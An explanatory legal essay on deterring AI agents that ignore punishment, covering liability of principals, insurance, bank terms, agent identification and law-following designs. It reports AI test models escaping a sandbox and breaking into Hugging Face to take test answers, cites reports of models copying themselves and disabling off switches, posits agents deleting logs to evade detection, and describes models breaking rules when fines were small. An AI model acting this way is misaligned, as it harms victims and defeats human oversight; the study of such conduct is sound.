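# Enforcing the law when an AI agent cannot be deterred: owners, intermediaries and chokepoints

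## What deterrence needs and how an AI agent fails to supply it

Legal systems prevent wrongdoing partly by deterrence. The law attaches a fine, damages or a prison term to an act, and most people who would end up worse off don't do it. AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human direction, can now do things for which a person might go to prison, and it is doubtful that the threat of punishment influences them. The state could keep putting pressure on the people who own or run an agent. It could also turn to the businesses the agent depends on, such as payment firms, hosting companies, suppliers of computing power and companies that sell access to AI models.

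### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to the account OpenAI published on 21 July (OpenAI 2026), it was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack software, so it had left off the filters that restrain its public products. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from the company's production database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

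The main victim was Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets its users download, but it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data had leaked. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried to reconstruct the events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's continued consent. Four other services were lesser victims. OpenAI added on 28 July that its models had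 used an account on each, one as a relay, one for storage and two only to read.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whom it was reporting. OpenAI's announcement came five days after that disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was saying he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

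The models could not stand trial because they are not legal persons, and they own nothing that a court could take. OpenAI, their principal (the person or organisation that owns, operates or instructs an agent), is easy to find, but a criminal case against it would still face the question of intent. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute in the United States, prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that nobody at OpenAI directed or even suggested the break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published reports, the text would read like an indictment with the confession included.

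Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not rely on the Act in its current form. Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless. But Calo thinks it should be easier to prove that a company could have foreseen such an attack now that such attacks have begun. This seems right, since a company can hardly claim surprise after the first one or two.

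Civil law reaches OpenAI more easily. A California law signed in 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court over the break-in. The group says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources, and it wants an injunction against further unauthorised access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

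Congress may add to these routes. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm urges strict liability for AI developers, meaning liability without proof of fault. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. All these routes target OpenAI and companies like it rather than the models. Breaking a legal threat into its parts helps explain why.

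### A formula for deterrence

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who first published it in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974, reprint) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and need not have unusual motives.

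In its simplest form the account reduces to a comparison of two numbers. Suppose that an offence brings a gain g, that the authorities catch the offender with probability p, and that they then impose a sanction worth s. Somebody who starts with wealth W and offends can expect to end up with W + g − ps. Somebody who abstains keeps W. So the offence pays when g is greater than ps. (This assumes that the offender values each unit of money equally and keeps the gain even when caught.)

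Two further quantities make the formula fit AI agents. One is a, the assets within the law's reach, since no court can collect more than there is. The other is w, the weight the actor gives to losing those assets. Becker had no need of a separate w, because the utility functions of economics already assume that people mind losing things. With both added, an actor offends when

g > w × p × min(s, a)

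where min(s, a) means the smaller of the sanction and the assets. For an ordinary person w is about 1. For an agent, g is whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue, which may be a test answer and no money at all, and w works as a rate of exchange between losses the law can inflict and that goal.

Suppose an offence yields a gain of 10,000 and the chance of being caught is 0.2. An actor with ample assets and w = 1 stays honest only if the sanction is at least 50,000, since 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000. (If the court also strips a caught offender of the gain, 40,000 is enough.) If the actor has only 5,000 in assets, the expected loss is 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000, however large the statutory sanction. Even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 5,000, half the gain. If w is 0, the right-hand side is 0 whatever the other numbers are.

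Legislators often respond to a wave of offences with heavier penalties. In the formula, a heavier sanction can make up for poor detection as long as the offender can pay it, but once the sanction s exceeds the offender's assets a, increasing it adds nothing. Prison partly solves this problem for human offenders, because even a penniless person has years to lose. An agent has no comparable years, and whether being switched off is a loss to it again depends on w.

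### Nobody identified, nobody able to pay, nobody who cares

A threat fails if nobody can connect the act to an actor. Hugging Face could describe the intruder's conduct in detail but did not know which model had driven it or who was running that model. OpenAI supplied the answer, having noticed the anomalous activity on its own side. A principal with less to gain from disclosure might have kept quiet.

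The remedy for a low p is to identify who is behind each agent. In the example, suppose p is 0.2 because victims notice four break-ins in five and investigators trace a quarter of those. If every agent carried a reliable link to a verified principal, so that investigators could trace every break-in victims noticed, p would rise to 0.8 and the sanction needed to deter would fall from 50,000 to 12,500.

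Identifying a person does little good if that person has no money. Legal scholars call a party judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay what the law would impose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat liability of $100,000 exactly like liability of $30,000. In the model, the injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x, and an accident causing a loss ℓ happens with probability p(x), which falls as care rises. Society does best when the injurer minimises x + p(x)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral injurer with assets y smaller than ℓ will instead minimise x + p(x)y. Below some level of assets, the injurer takes no care.

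Suppose an agent's operator is in that position and can spend $2,000 on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 6 per cent. The safeguard saves $4,000 in expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the operator has only $30,000 to lose, so under strict liability the safeguard saves the operator only $1,200, and the operator doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, an operator who takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would count the safeguard as proper care, spending $2,000 on it removes an expected liability of $3,000, so the operator has reason to buy it. Shavell likewise concludes that the problem is less pronounced under negligence. Ohm's proposal of strict liability would therefore have more effect on a company as large as OpenAI than on a small operator, or on a shell company set up to run agents and own nothing else.

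Insurance is the usual remedy for a low a, but an injurer with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards $70,000 of liability that the injurer would never have had to pay. So the law may have to make insurance compulsory. As Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, required insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how much care a customer takes, and to weaken it when they cannot. An insurer could probably check whether an operator keeps its test machines off the internet, but checking how well a developer has trained a model is harder. The state can instead require anyone who wants to take part in the activity to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) notes that this shuts out some people merely because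 they are poor.

Both remedies work on a principal. Neither changes the agent's own behaviour if w is 0, because an agent that gives no weight to losses is indifferent to them, even when they are well insured or certain. The remedy in that case is to train or design the agent so that legal consequences, or the legal rule itself, affect what it does. Researchers have begun to test experimentally whether current models already respond to sanctions.

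The Hugging Face incident does not settle the value of w. OpenAI's description fits a system for which legal risk counted for nothing, but OpenAI had removed the usual restraints and set the models a task that called for advanced attacks. An agent with w = 0 may also still obey the law. Training may leave it with no tendency to pursue gains by unlawful means, in which case g is 0 as well and no threat is necessary. But fear of a penalty cannot act as a second line of defence with such an agent, as it can with people who are tempted to break the law.

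### Removing the means

An older way to prevent wrongdoing is to take away the means to offend, which does not depend on what the offender wants. Criminologists call this incapacitation. Locking up a burglar is one example, and revoking a dangerous driver's licence is another, though it is less reliable.

Both companies used incapacitation in July 2026. Hugging Face closed the route the intruder had used, removed the intruder from the affected machines and cancelled the credentials it had taken. This defence worked before anybody there knew whose agent the intruder was. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It would be odd to call these measures punishment, since they didn't depend on the prototype minding or having anything to lose. Of the four remedies, only incapacitation needs no identified culprit, no assets and no concern for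 loss.

But cutting off an agent requires somebody who controls a thing it needs, notices the harmful use in time, and can block that use without cutting off too many lawful users. Hugging Face could act because the intruder was on its own machines. When an agent works elsewhere, the controls belong to the companies whose accounts it uses, the host it runs on, and the developer of its model. Congress is considering one such control in the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

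### Three kinds of agent

How much the state must rely on removing the means depends on whether the agent has a principal whom a court can reach and who can pay. In the documented Hugging Face incident, the models had such a principal. No human directed the break-in, but OpenAI owned the models, ran the test and could switch them off. Even if threats against the models cannot work, threats against OpenAI can, provided that they lead it to take more care.

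Other agents have a principal who is out of reach or insolvent. AI Law Wiki, a secondary source, reports that a briefing in the House of Representatives covered an attempt by Beijing-backed hackers to carry out a fully automated cyberattack with Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. An American court can do little to hackers whom a foreign government shelters, so p is in practice close to 0 even when investigators know who did it. The concern about insolvent principals currently rests more on Shavell's reasoning about accidents in general than on any known incident with an agent. Extending that reasoning to agents is a modest extrapolation, since running an agent costs far less than the damage it can do.

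An agent with no principal remains hypothetical. It would have to keep running after its owner had lost control of it, died or dissolved, with nobody else taking it over. The closest evidence is a report by the news site Semafor that developers or testers have caught models trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable an off switch. These attempts don't show that an agent could survive for months without an owner and pay its own bills. Even an agent that could do so would need a computer to run on, and unless it had hijacked one, a company would be renting the machine out.

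## The view that the people behind the agent remain the right target

Nobody has yet documented an agent without a principal, so the simplest response to an agent that ignores threats is to threaten its principal. The principal is the person or company that chose to run the agent, decided what it could access and hoped to gain from it. People and companies mind losing money even if the agent does not, so the law can work by deterring the principal alone.

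In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan traces non-human legal persons over two thousand years, from the Roman universitas (a corporate body) to the modern company, the Hindu idol and the river. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. A river can't be deterred any more than an AI model can, and courts deal with its guardians instead. Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise conclude in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an agent's conduct to others achieves the practical aims of those who support legal personhood for AI.

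The principal is also well placed to prevent harm. It can pick a better-tested model, narrow the agent's permissions, cap its spending or decide not to use an agent at all. A bank or a hosting company sees only what crosses its own systems, and when it refuses service out of caution, lawful customers suffer. On this view, shifting enforcement to these intermediaries would burden firms that have done nothing wrong to solve a problem that the law of principals already solves.

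### Liability without a guilty mind

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was blameless. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a California hospital that was held not vicariously liable in 1995 for an employee's sexual assault, because the assault was outside the scope of employment. OpenAI's models would fit the rule better than that employee did, since they broke into Hugging Face while pursuing the task OpenAI had set. But vicarious liability normally requires the agent itself to have committed a wrong, and it is unclear how a court should find fault in something that is not a legal person.

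Negligence concerns the principal's own conduct, so the claimant must show that the principal failed to take reasonable care in choosing, training or supervising the agent, and that this caused the harm. In a claim against OpenAI, the parties would argue about whether a careful company would have run models with their filters off behind the barriers OpenAI had built. A defendant may reply that nobody could have foreseen such a strange chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that in personal injury cases a developer should not escape liability merely because the agent caused the harm in a novel, complex or obscure way.

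Under strict liability, the claimant only has to prove that the principal's agent did the act and that the act caused the harm, without having to establish what the agent intended or whether it can intend anything.

Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer knew or wanted, so a principal might escape them by handing the act to software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to close this gap. Courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. And where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human, courts should instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. Where the law holds humans to strict liability, or to the high standard it sets for trustees and other fiduciaries, the same standard should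 apply when they use an AI, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by replacing a human worker with a program.

Their argument depends on the law's reasons for considering a defendant's state of mind. A newspaper that had to pay for every honest mistake about a politician would publish less, so American law requires the politician to prove that the paper knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and that fear of a lawsuit does not silence it. An agent that does not fear lawsuits is hard to deter, but the law also has one less reason to be lenient with it.

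The people who use agents can still be deterred, however. Replacing the intent requirement of a crime with a test of reasonableness would also expose people who were only careless to prosecution. The argument is therefore more persuasive for damages and fines than for prison.

Even a principal who fears liability has to be able to control the agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, what it must report and whether it may delegate to other agents. Employers handle such gaps with incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt argues that these might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

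Despite this difficulty, liability can influence a principal who does not understand the agent. Somebody who cannot follow a thousand transactions a minute can still cap the size of each one. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to run fewer agents, because it pays for whatever harm its care does not prevent. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, however many agents it runs.

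### A payment to a sanctioned wallet

Sanctions law already works this way. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not deal, and identifies digital wallets belonging to some of them. In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) ask who is liable if an AI agent sends money to one of these wallets. OFAC had recently added two wallets linked to Iran's central bank to the list, after the token issuer Tether and American law enforcement froze about $344 million in them.

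Suppose an American company gives an agent a wallet of stablecoins (digital tokens that usually track the dollar), a spending limit and the job of paying suppliers. An ordinary-looking invoice lists one of the Iranian wallets. The agent pays it within seconds, and no employee sees the payment. OFAC can impose a civil penalty on the company without showing that the agent or anyone at the company knew whose wallet it was.

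Traditional agency law assumes an agent that can consent to act for somebody, and whether software can do so is unsettled. Enzer and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, expect the authorities to care more about who funded the wallet, who set the agent's permissions, who could have blocked the payment and who benefited. In the example, the company did or could have done all these things. The lawyers expect whoever deployed the agent to be the first target. They also see some legal exposure for wallet providers that sign payments and token issuers that can freeze them, so even on this view the principal is not the only possible target.

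Even under strict liability, OFAC can choose not to fine a company. In deciding whether to act, it considers whether the company had controls in place, cooperated and reported the payment itself. Care is therefore a reason for leniency, but the government does not have to prove carelessness to establish civil liability. Criminal penalties still require a knowing or wilful violation, though a company could be liable for wilful blindness if it knows its agent deals with poorly vetted parties and deliberately avoids screening them.

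Suppose an unscreened agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of paying a listed wallet, OFAC traces every such payment, and the fine is $200,000. The expected fine is then $10,000 a year. A company would buy a $3,000 screening service that cut the chance to 1 per cent, because it would reduce the expected fine by $8,000. If OFAC had to prove knowledge, a company that had never looked would usually expect to pay nothing, and screening would only create evidence against it. Even under strict liability, if OFAC traced only one payment in four to the company behind it, the service would reduce the expected fine by only $2,000, less than its price, and the company would not buy it.

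Enzer and colleagues published their article in July 2026, before any enforcement action over an agent's payment. Their account of who would face enforcement first is a forecast, though it rests on an existing rule.

### The banks' terms

American banks have begun to use their contracts to make customers bear the loss when an AI agent goes wrong. In a notice on its online user agreement, Citi (2026) cautions customers against using outside AI agents and notes that they are responsible for what such agents do on their behalf. According to a TechCrunch report that Inteligencia (2026) relays in *AI Agent Liability*, this extends to security failures, so a Citi customer whose agent leaks a password is responsible for what the hackers then do. The added liability does not apply to Citi's own AI agents. PNC changed its terms in the same week of November, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar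 warning.

Under Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, the bank may treat requests from an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and it may block some tools (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). According to the agreement as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), the bank does not screen what agents do, even when an attacker has planted instructions in the material an agent reads. Customers must withdraw an agent's permission themselves, keep proof that they did so and produce it on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank.

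According to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*, the bank explains that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it cannot always see them do it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on. Wells Fargo's terms seem to make the customer pay for whatever the agent did before the bank heard about the instruction to stop.

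Federal law limits how far such terms can go. Regulation E caps what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. Under the Regulation E section of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. The cap does not cover business accounts or wire transfers. It also doesn't help when the customer gave somebody access to the account, because that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise, which explains why Wells Fargo puts so much weight on notice. According to Colliander, neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to. A hacker who steals a password from an agent looks more like an ordinary thief, and the customer then has a fair argument that Regulation E overrides Citi's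 terms.

Regulators have been slow to take a position. Federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance throughout the year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). By early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers in the field expect litigation.

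The banks' terms follow this view by placing the loss on the person who set the agent running, but they are weak support for it. They bind only the bank and its customer, so they give nothing to a stranger whom the agent harms. Retail customers also have little control over the agent. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals and not every click. A company can test an agent before relying on it, but someone who has installed a shopping assistant can do little except stop using it, and will do that only after reading the terms.

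Some banks are also keeping outside agents away from accounts altogether. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America says its limits will last while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. Caution may not be the only motive, since lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more.

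### Counting agents

All of this assumes that someone can connect the harmful act to a principal. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined case set in 2030. Claude, Anthropic's model, offers to speed up a user's home internet connection, and the user accepts. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on an OpenAI model and sends out small open-weight agents to examine nearby networks. Those agents consult an outside mapping service that has AI agents of its own. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain an approval from an agent with a Claude label that nobody recognises, and the small agents stopped running long ago.

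An investigator would first want to know how many agents took part, and the question has no obvious answer. The seventeen copies began as identical programs, but each had its own task and memory. Several models contributed a step, and perhaps none carried out the whole offence. A human suspect keeps one body from the crime to the trial, but a running copy of a model can split into many, merge its work with that of others and then vanish, and its name in the logs may be false. Even an innocent principal risks liability, so all principals would prefer that nobody could trace their agents. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

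Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin identification, which ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as a bank must know its customers, and thick identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a sanction can fall on the unit that misbehaved. They consider thick identification necessary because holding humans liable is not always enough, even when the responsible human is easy to find. If a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage, it may be useful to hold Walmart liable, but it would be perverse if the law could do nothing to the employee, who knew the plan and could most easily have abandoned it.

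Their remedy for both problems is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The human owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. A contract or transfer of assets would be legally valid only if it carried the certificate, so each could be traced to an identifiable owner. The A-corp would also own the money and computing power its agents need. Its managers would then have reason to keep control away from AIs with other goals, and to avoid having to pay damages that would reduce those resources. A-corps that chose their staff badly would run out of money and disappear.

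The scheme would work well for commerce, where the other side wants a valid contract and can insist on a certificate. It is much less use against a break-in. OpenAI's models needed no legal recognition to enter Hugging Face's database, and an agent bent on theft would not show its certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would be insufficient, and suggest imposing mandates at chokepoints such as access to American markets and computing power. Suppliers of computing power would then have to turn away agents without a certificate, so a remedy meant to keep enforcement focused on principals would rely on suppliers.

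### Compulsory insurance and its limits

An A-corp with an identifiable owner may still be unable to pay damages, like any other judgment-proof principal. If the law requires insurance before anyone may run an agent, victims have a fund to claim from, and the premium can give the principal a reason to take care.

The operator in the earlier example had $30,000 and would not spend $2,000 on a safeguard that cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 6 per cent. If the law required insurance for the full $100,000, an insurer that could verify the safeguard and charged only for expected losses would charge $10,000 without it and $6,000 with it. The operator would save $4,000 by spending $2,000, and so would buy the safeguard. If the insurer could not verify the safeguard, the premium would be the same either way and the operator would save nothing by buying it. The operator would then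 have less incentive to buy it than with no insurance, when the safeguard at least reduced the operator's own expected loss by $1,200.

The amount of cover matters too. If the operator is a shell company with no other assets and the law requires only $40,000 of cover, the safeguard lowers the premium by at most $1,600, so the company does without the safeguard. Legislators could require more cover, but insurers have few past claims to price it from. The risk is also more concentrated than in car insurance, where accidents mostly happen one at a time. Thousands of operators may run the same model, and one flaw in it could bring all their claims at once.

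Insurance is also a poor answer to deliberate wrongdoing. Insurers generally refuse to cover harm that a policyholder causes on purpose. A statute can make them pay the victim anyway and let them seek repayment from the culprit, but a culprit with no assets loses nothing.

A duty to insure also needs someone to enforce it. The police can enforce car insurance because cars have number plates and can be stopped. With an AI agent, somebody would have to check the insurance policy before letting the agent run or spend money, and the obvious candidates are again the host, the model provider and the payment firm.

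### Principals beyond both remedies

Certificates and insurance help with principals who are generally willing to comply, or who need the approval of somebody who is. They do little about hackers protected by a foreign government, since no American court can make them register an agent or buy a policy. They also do little about a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private machine under a false name. An agent still running after its owner died would have nobody to register it or pay its premiums.

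In a less dramatic case, which may be the most common, a solvent, insured and identifiable company takes every precaution worth its cost, but its agent still does harm because nobody could predict how it would pursue its task. Strict liability compensates the victim and may persuade the company to run fewer agents, but it cannot make the company prevent harm it had no practical way of preventing.

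## The view that agents can be made to respond to law

Threatening a careful company with heavier penalties does little to stop its agent from breaking the law in ways nobody predicted. Some legal scholars and AI researchers would change the agent instead. Developers could build it to count legal sanctions against an action, which would raise w, the weight it gives to losses, above zero. They could also train it to obey the law even when nobody is threatening it. Or legislators could give the agent property or a legal status that a court could take away.

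### Sanctions as a cost

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, imagine a trading agent whose owner has told it only to maximise profit. The agent discovers that it can move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone fills them, a form of market manipulation known as spoofing. No human intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, and the agent lacks the moral capacities that criminal law requires of a defendant, so there is nobody to convict. They would stop looking for somebody to blame. They argue that Becker's rational offender is a poor description of people but a good one of a machine that maximises a score, which they call a *machina economica*.

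The machine picks the action with the highest expected utility, which it works out by adding up over the possible states of the world:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(action, state)

In their example, manipulation yields 10 units if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because the trader's reputation suffers. Honest trading yields 2 either way. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, manipulation has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, so the machine manipulates. A sanction of 100 reduces the payoff from detected manipulation to −92. The expected value of manipulation is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 92 = −10.4, and the machine trades honestly.

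Any sanction above 38 would have been enough here, since 9.6 − 0.2 × 38 = 2. Nerantzi and Sartor's basic rule is that a criminal sanction should exceed both the harm to the victim and the gain to the offender. That rule is too weak on its own. A sanction of 11 exceeds the gain of 10 but still leaves manipulation worth 7.4, because detection is so unlikely.

They would still cap the sanction. A person may break the letter of the criminal law in self-defence or an emergency, but a machine facing an enormous penalty would never do so, however much was at stake. The authorities may also blame the wrong agent. A machine that weighs costs can also handle the parts of civil law where paying is acceptable. For example, it can break a contract and compensate the other side when that is cheaper for everyone.

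The scheme demands a lot of the machine, which must foresee the outcomes of its actions, measure them all on one scale that includes its user's money, and choose the highest total. Nerantzi and Sartor also assume that it can estimate the chance of detection but cannot change it. This is the weakest assumption, because an agent that can place orders can perhaps also delete logs or trade through somebody else's account. If it could cut the chance of detection from 20 to 5 per cent, manipulation would be worth 4.9 even with the sanction of 100, so the agent would manipulate again. Human offenders have the same incentive to hide, but the agent's designers would have built that incentive into it.

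Most current agents run on language models, which have no explicit utility function that a developer could add a fine to. Nerantzi and Sartor accepted in 2024 that true *machinae economicae* were rare and found mostly in laboratories. A developer might get a similar effect by penalising unlawful acts during training, or by having a separate program price each proposed action.

Someone would also have to install the mechanism. Nerantzi and Sartor would require whoever deploys an agent to do so where suitable technology exists. Under the approach of the *AI Crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, only principals who leave out such a mechanism or delegate carelessly to an agent should be punished. The threat of punishment therefore still falls on a person, and a criminal running an open-weight model could leave the mechanism out.

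### Obedience without a threat

Nerantzi and Sartor also describe a *machina legalis*, which rules out unlawful actions before it compares the rest. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) similarly propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design agents to obey human laws. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before entrusting agents with government power, it is essential to verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. A human official can refuse an illegal order, and that safeguard disappears if the official is replaced by an agent that carries out every instruction.

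The law normally places duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes the central innovation of O'Keefe and colleagues as "legal actorship" without legal personhood. An agent would have legal duties and could be held accountable, but it would not gain the full rights of a person.

Obedience of this kind has the advantage of not depending on detection. A market regulator does not need to watch an agent that never considers spoofing. But the agent still has to notice the legal question, usually while doing something else. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a founder who sets three agents to work without oversight. One scrapes websites for market research, perhaps in breach of their terms of service. Another borrows ideas from patent databases for a prototype. The third writes glowing forecasts for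 investors, which may amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. Nobody has told the agents to break the law, and a human lawyer would want more facts before saying whether they had.

Kolt expects further trouble as agents become more capable, because human law did not develop with such actors in mind and agents may come to influence the rules that bind them. A more immediate problem is that an agent may obey the law in tests but not elsewhere, and if training fails this way, there is no penalty to fall back on.

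### Fines in a procurement test

Some current models behave as though a legal rule binds them, and others as though they may break it when the gain exceeds the penalty. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation covered large purchases and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

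When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The experimenters then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell to 34 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 48 per cent for its Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100 per cent. A fine no larger than the saving cannot deter a company that will probably escape an audit, so the two Google models had calculated correctly. When the fine rose to $7,200 and an audit became likely, Gemini returned to full compliance. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, where fining parents for collecting their children late led more of them to come late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

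Gemini's behaviour looked like that of a *machina economica* only when the rule was a command. When the prompt said the rule was optional, Gemini complied in 18 per cent of trials, even when the fine was large and likely. The company faced the same costs in both cases, so a machine that only compared costs would have chosen a certified supplier in both. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials and could be off by about ten percentage points either way, too little to explain gaps this large.

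The experiment also shows how easily models can be led to disobey. With the rule stated neutrally and the small fine in place, a user's mention of an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reached 45 per cent, and three models stayed at zero. These results suggest that writing "obey the law" in the prompt is a poor substitute for designing obedience in, as O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to do, though they don't refute that proposal.

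In all these trials, the company would have paid the fine. That is enough for Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal, because their machine takes its user's losses into account. But proposals to give agents something of their own to lose work only if an agent takes its own losses into account.

### Giving an agent something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future AI systems that match human abilities and pursue their own goals. They argue that humans and such systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other first, although the resulting conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for certain wrongs, as companies can. They say a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, would have little effect,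 while economic rights would allow a long series of small trades that benefit both sides.

Invented payoffs show how that could change the outcome. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff if neither attacks. Peace is then worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 from attacking alone. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so the rights help only if both sides trust them to last.

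Other proposals target agents that may have no owner to answer for them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a damage claim when the owner is abroad or behind shell companies. They suggest a court could similarly seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software. The agent would need an address, a stable identity that others can find and sanction, which it might get by registering with a trusted authority. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person, and a "legal kill switch" that revokes the agent's authority to act.

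Property gives a court something to take, but owning it does not make an agent care about losing it. In the deterrence formula, property raises a and leaves w unchanged. The systems Salib and Goldstein describe would probably care, because money helps with most long-term plans. The models that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing the answers to one test, and it is hard to see what future trade they would have given up to get them. Seizing an agent's capital could still compensate its victims. Revoking its registration could also stop an agent that is wholly indifferent to the loss, but this would be incapacitation rather than deterrence, and it would work only if banks, hosts and customers refused to deal with unregistered agents.

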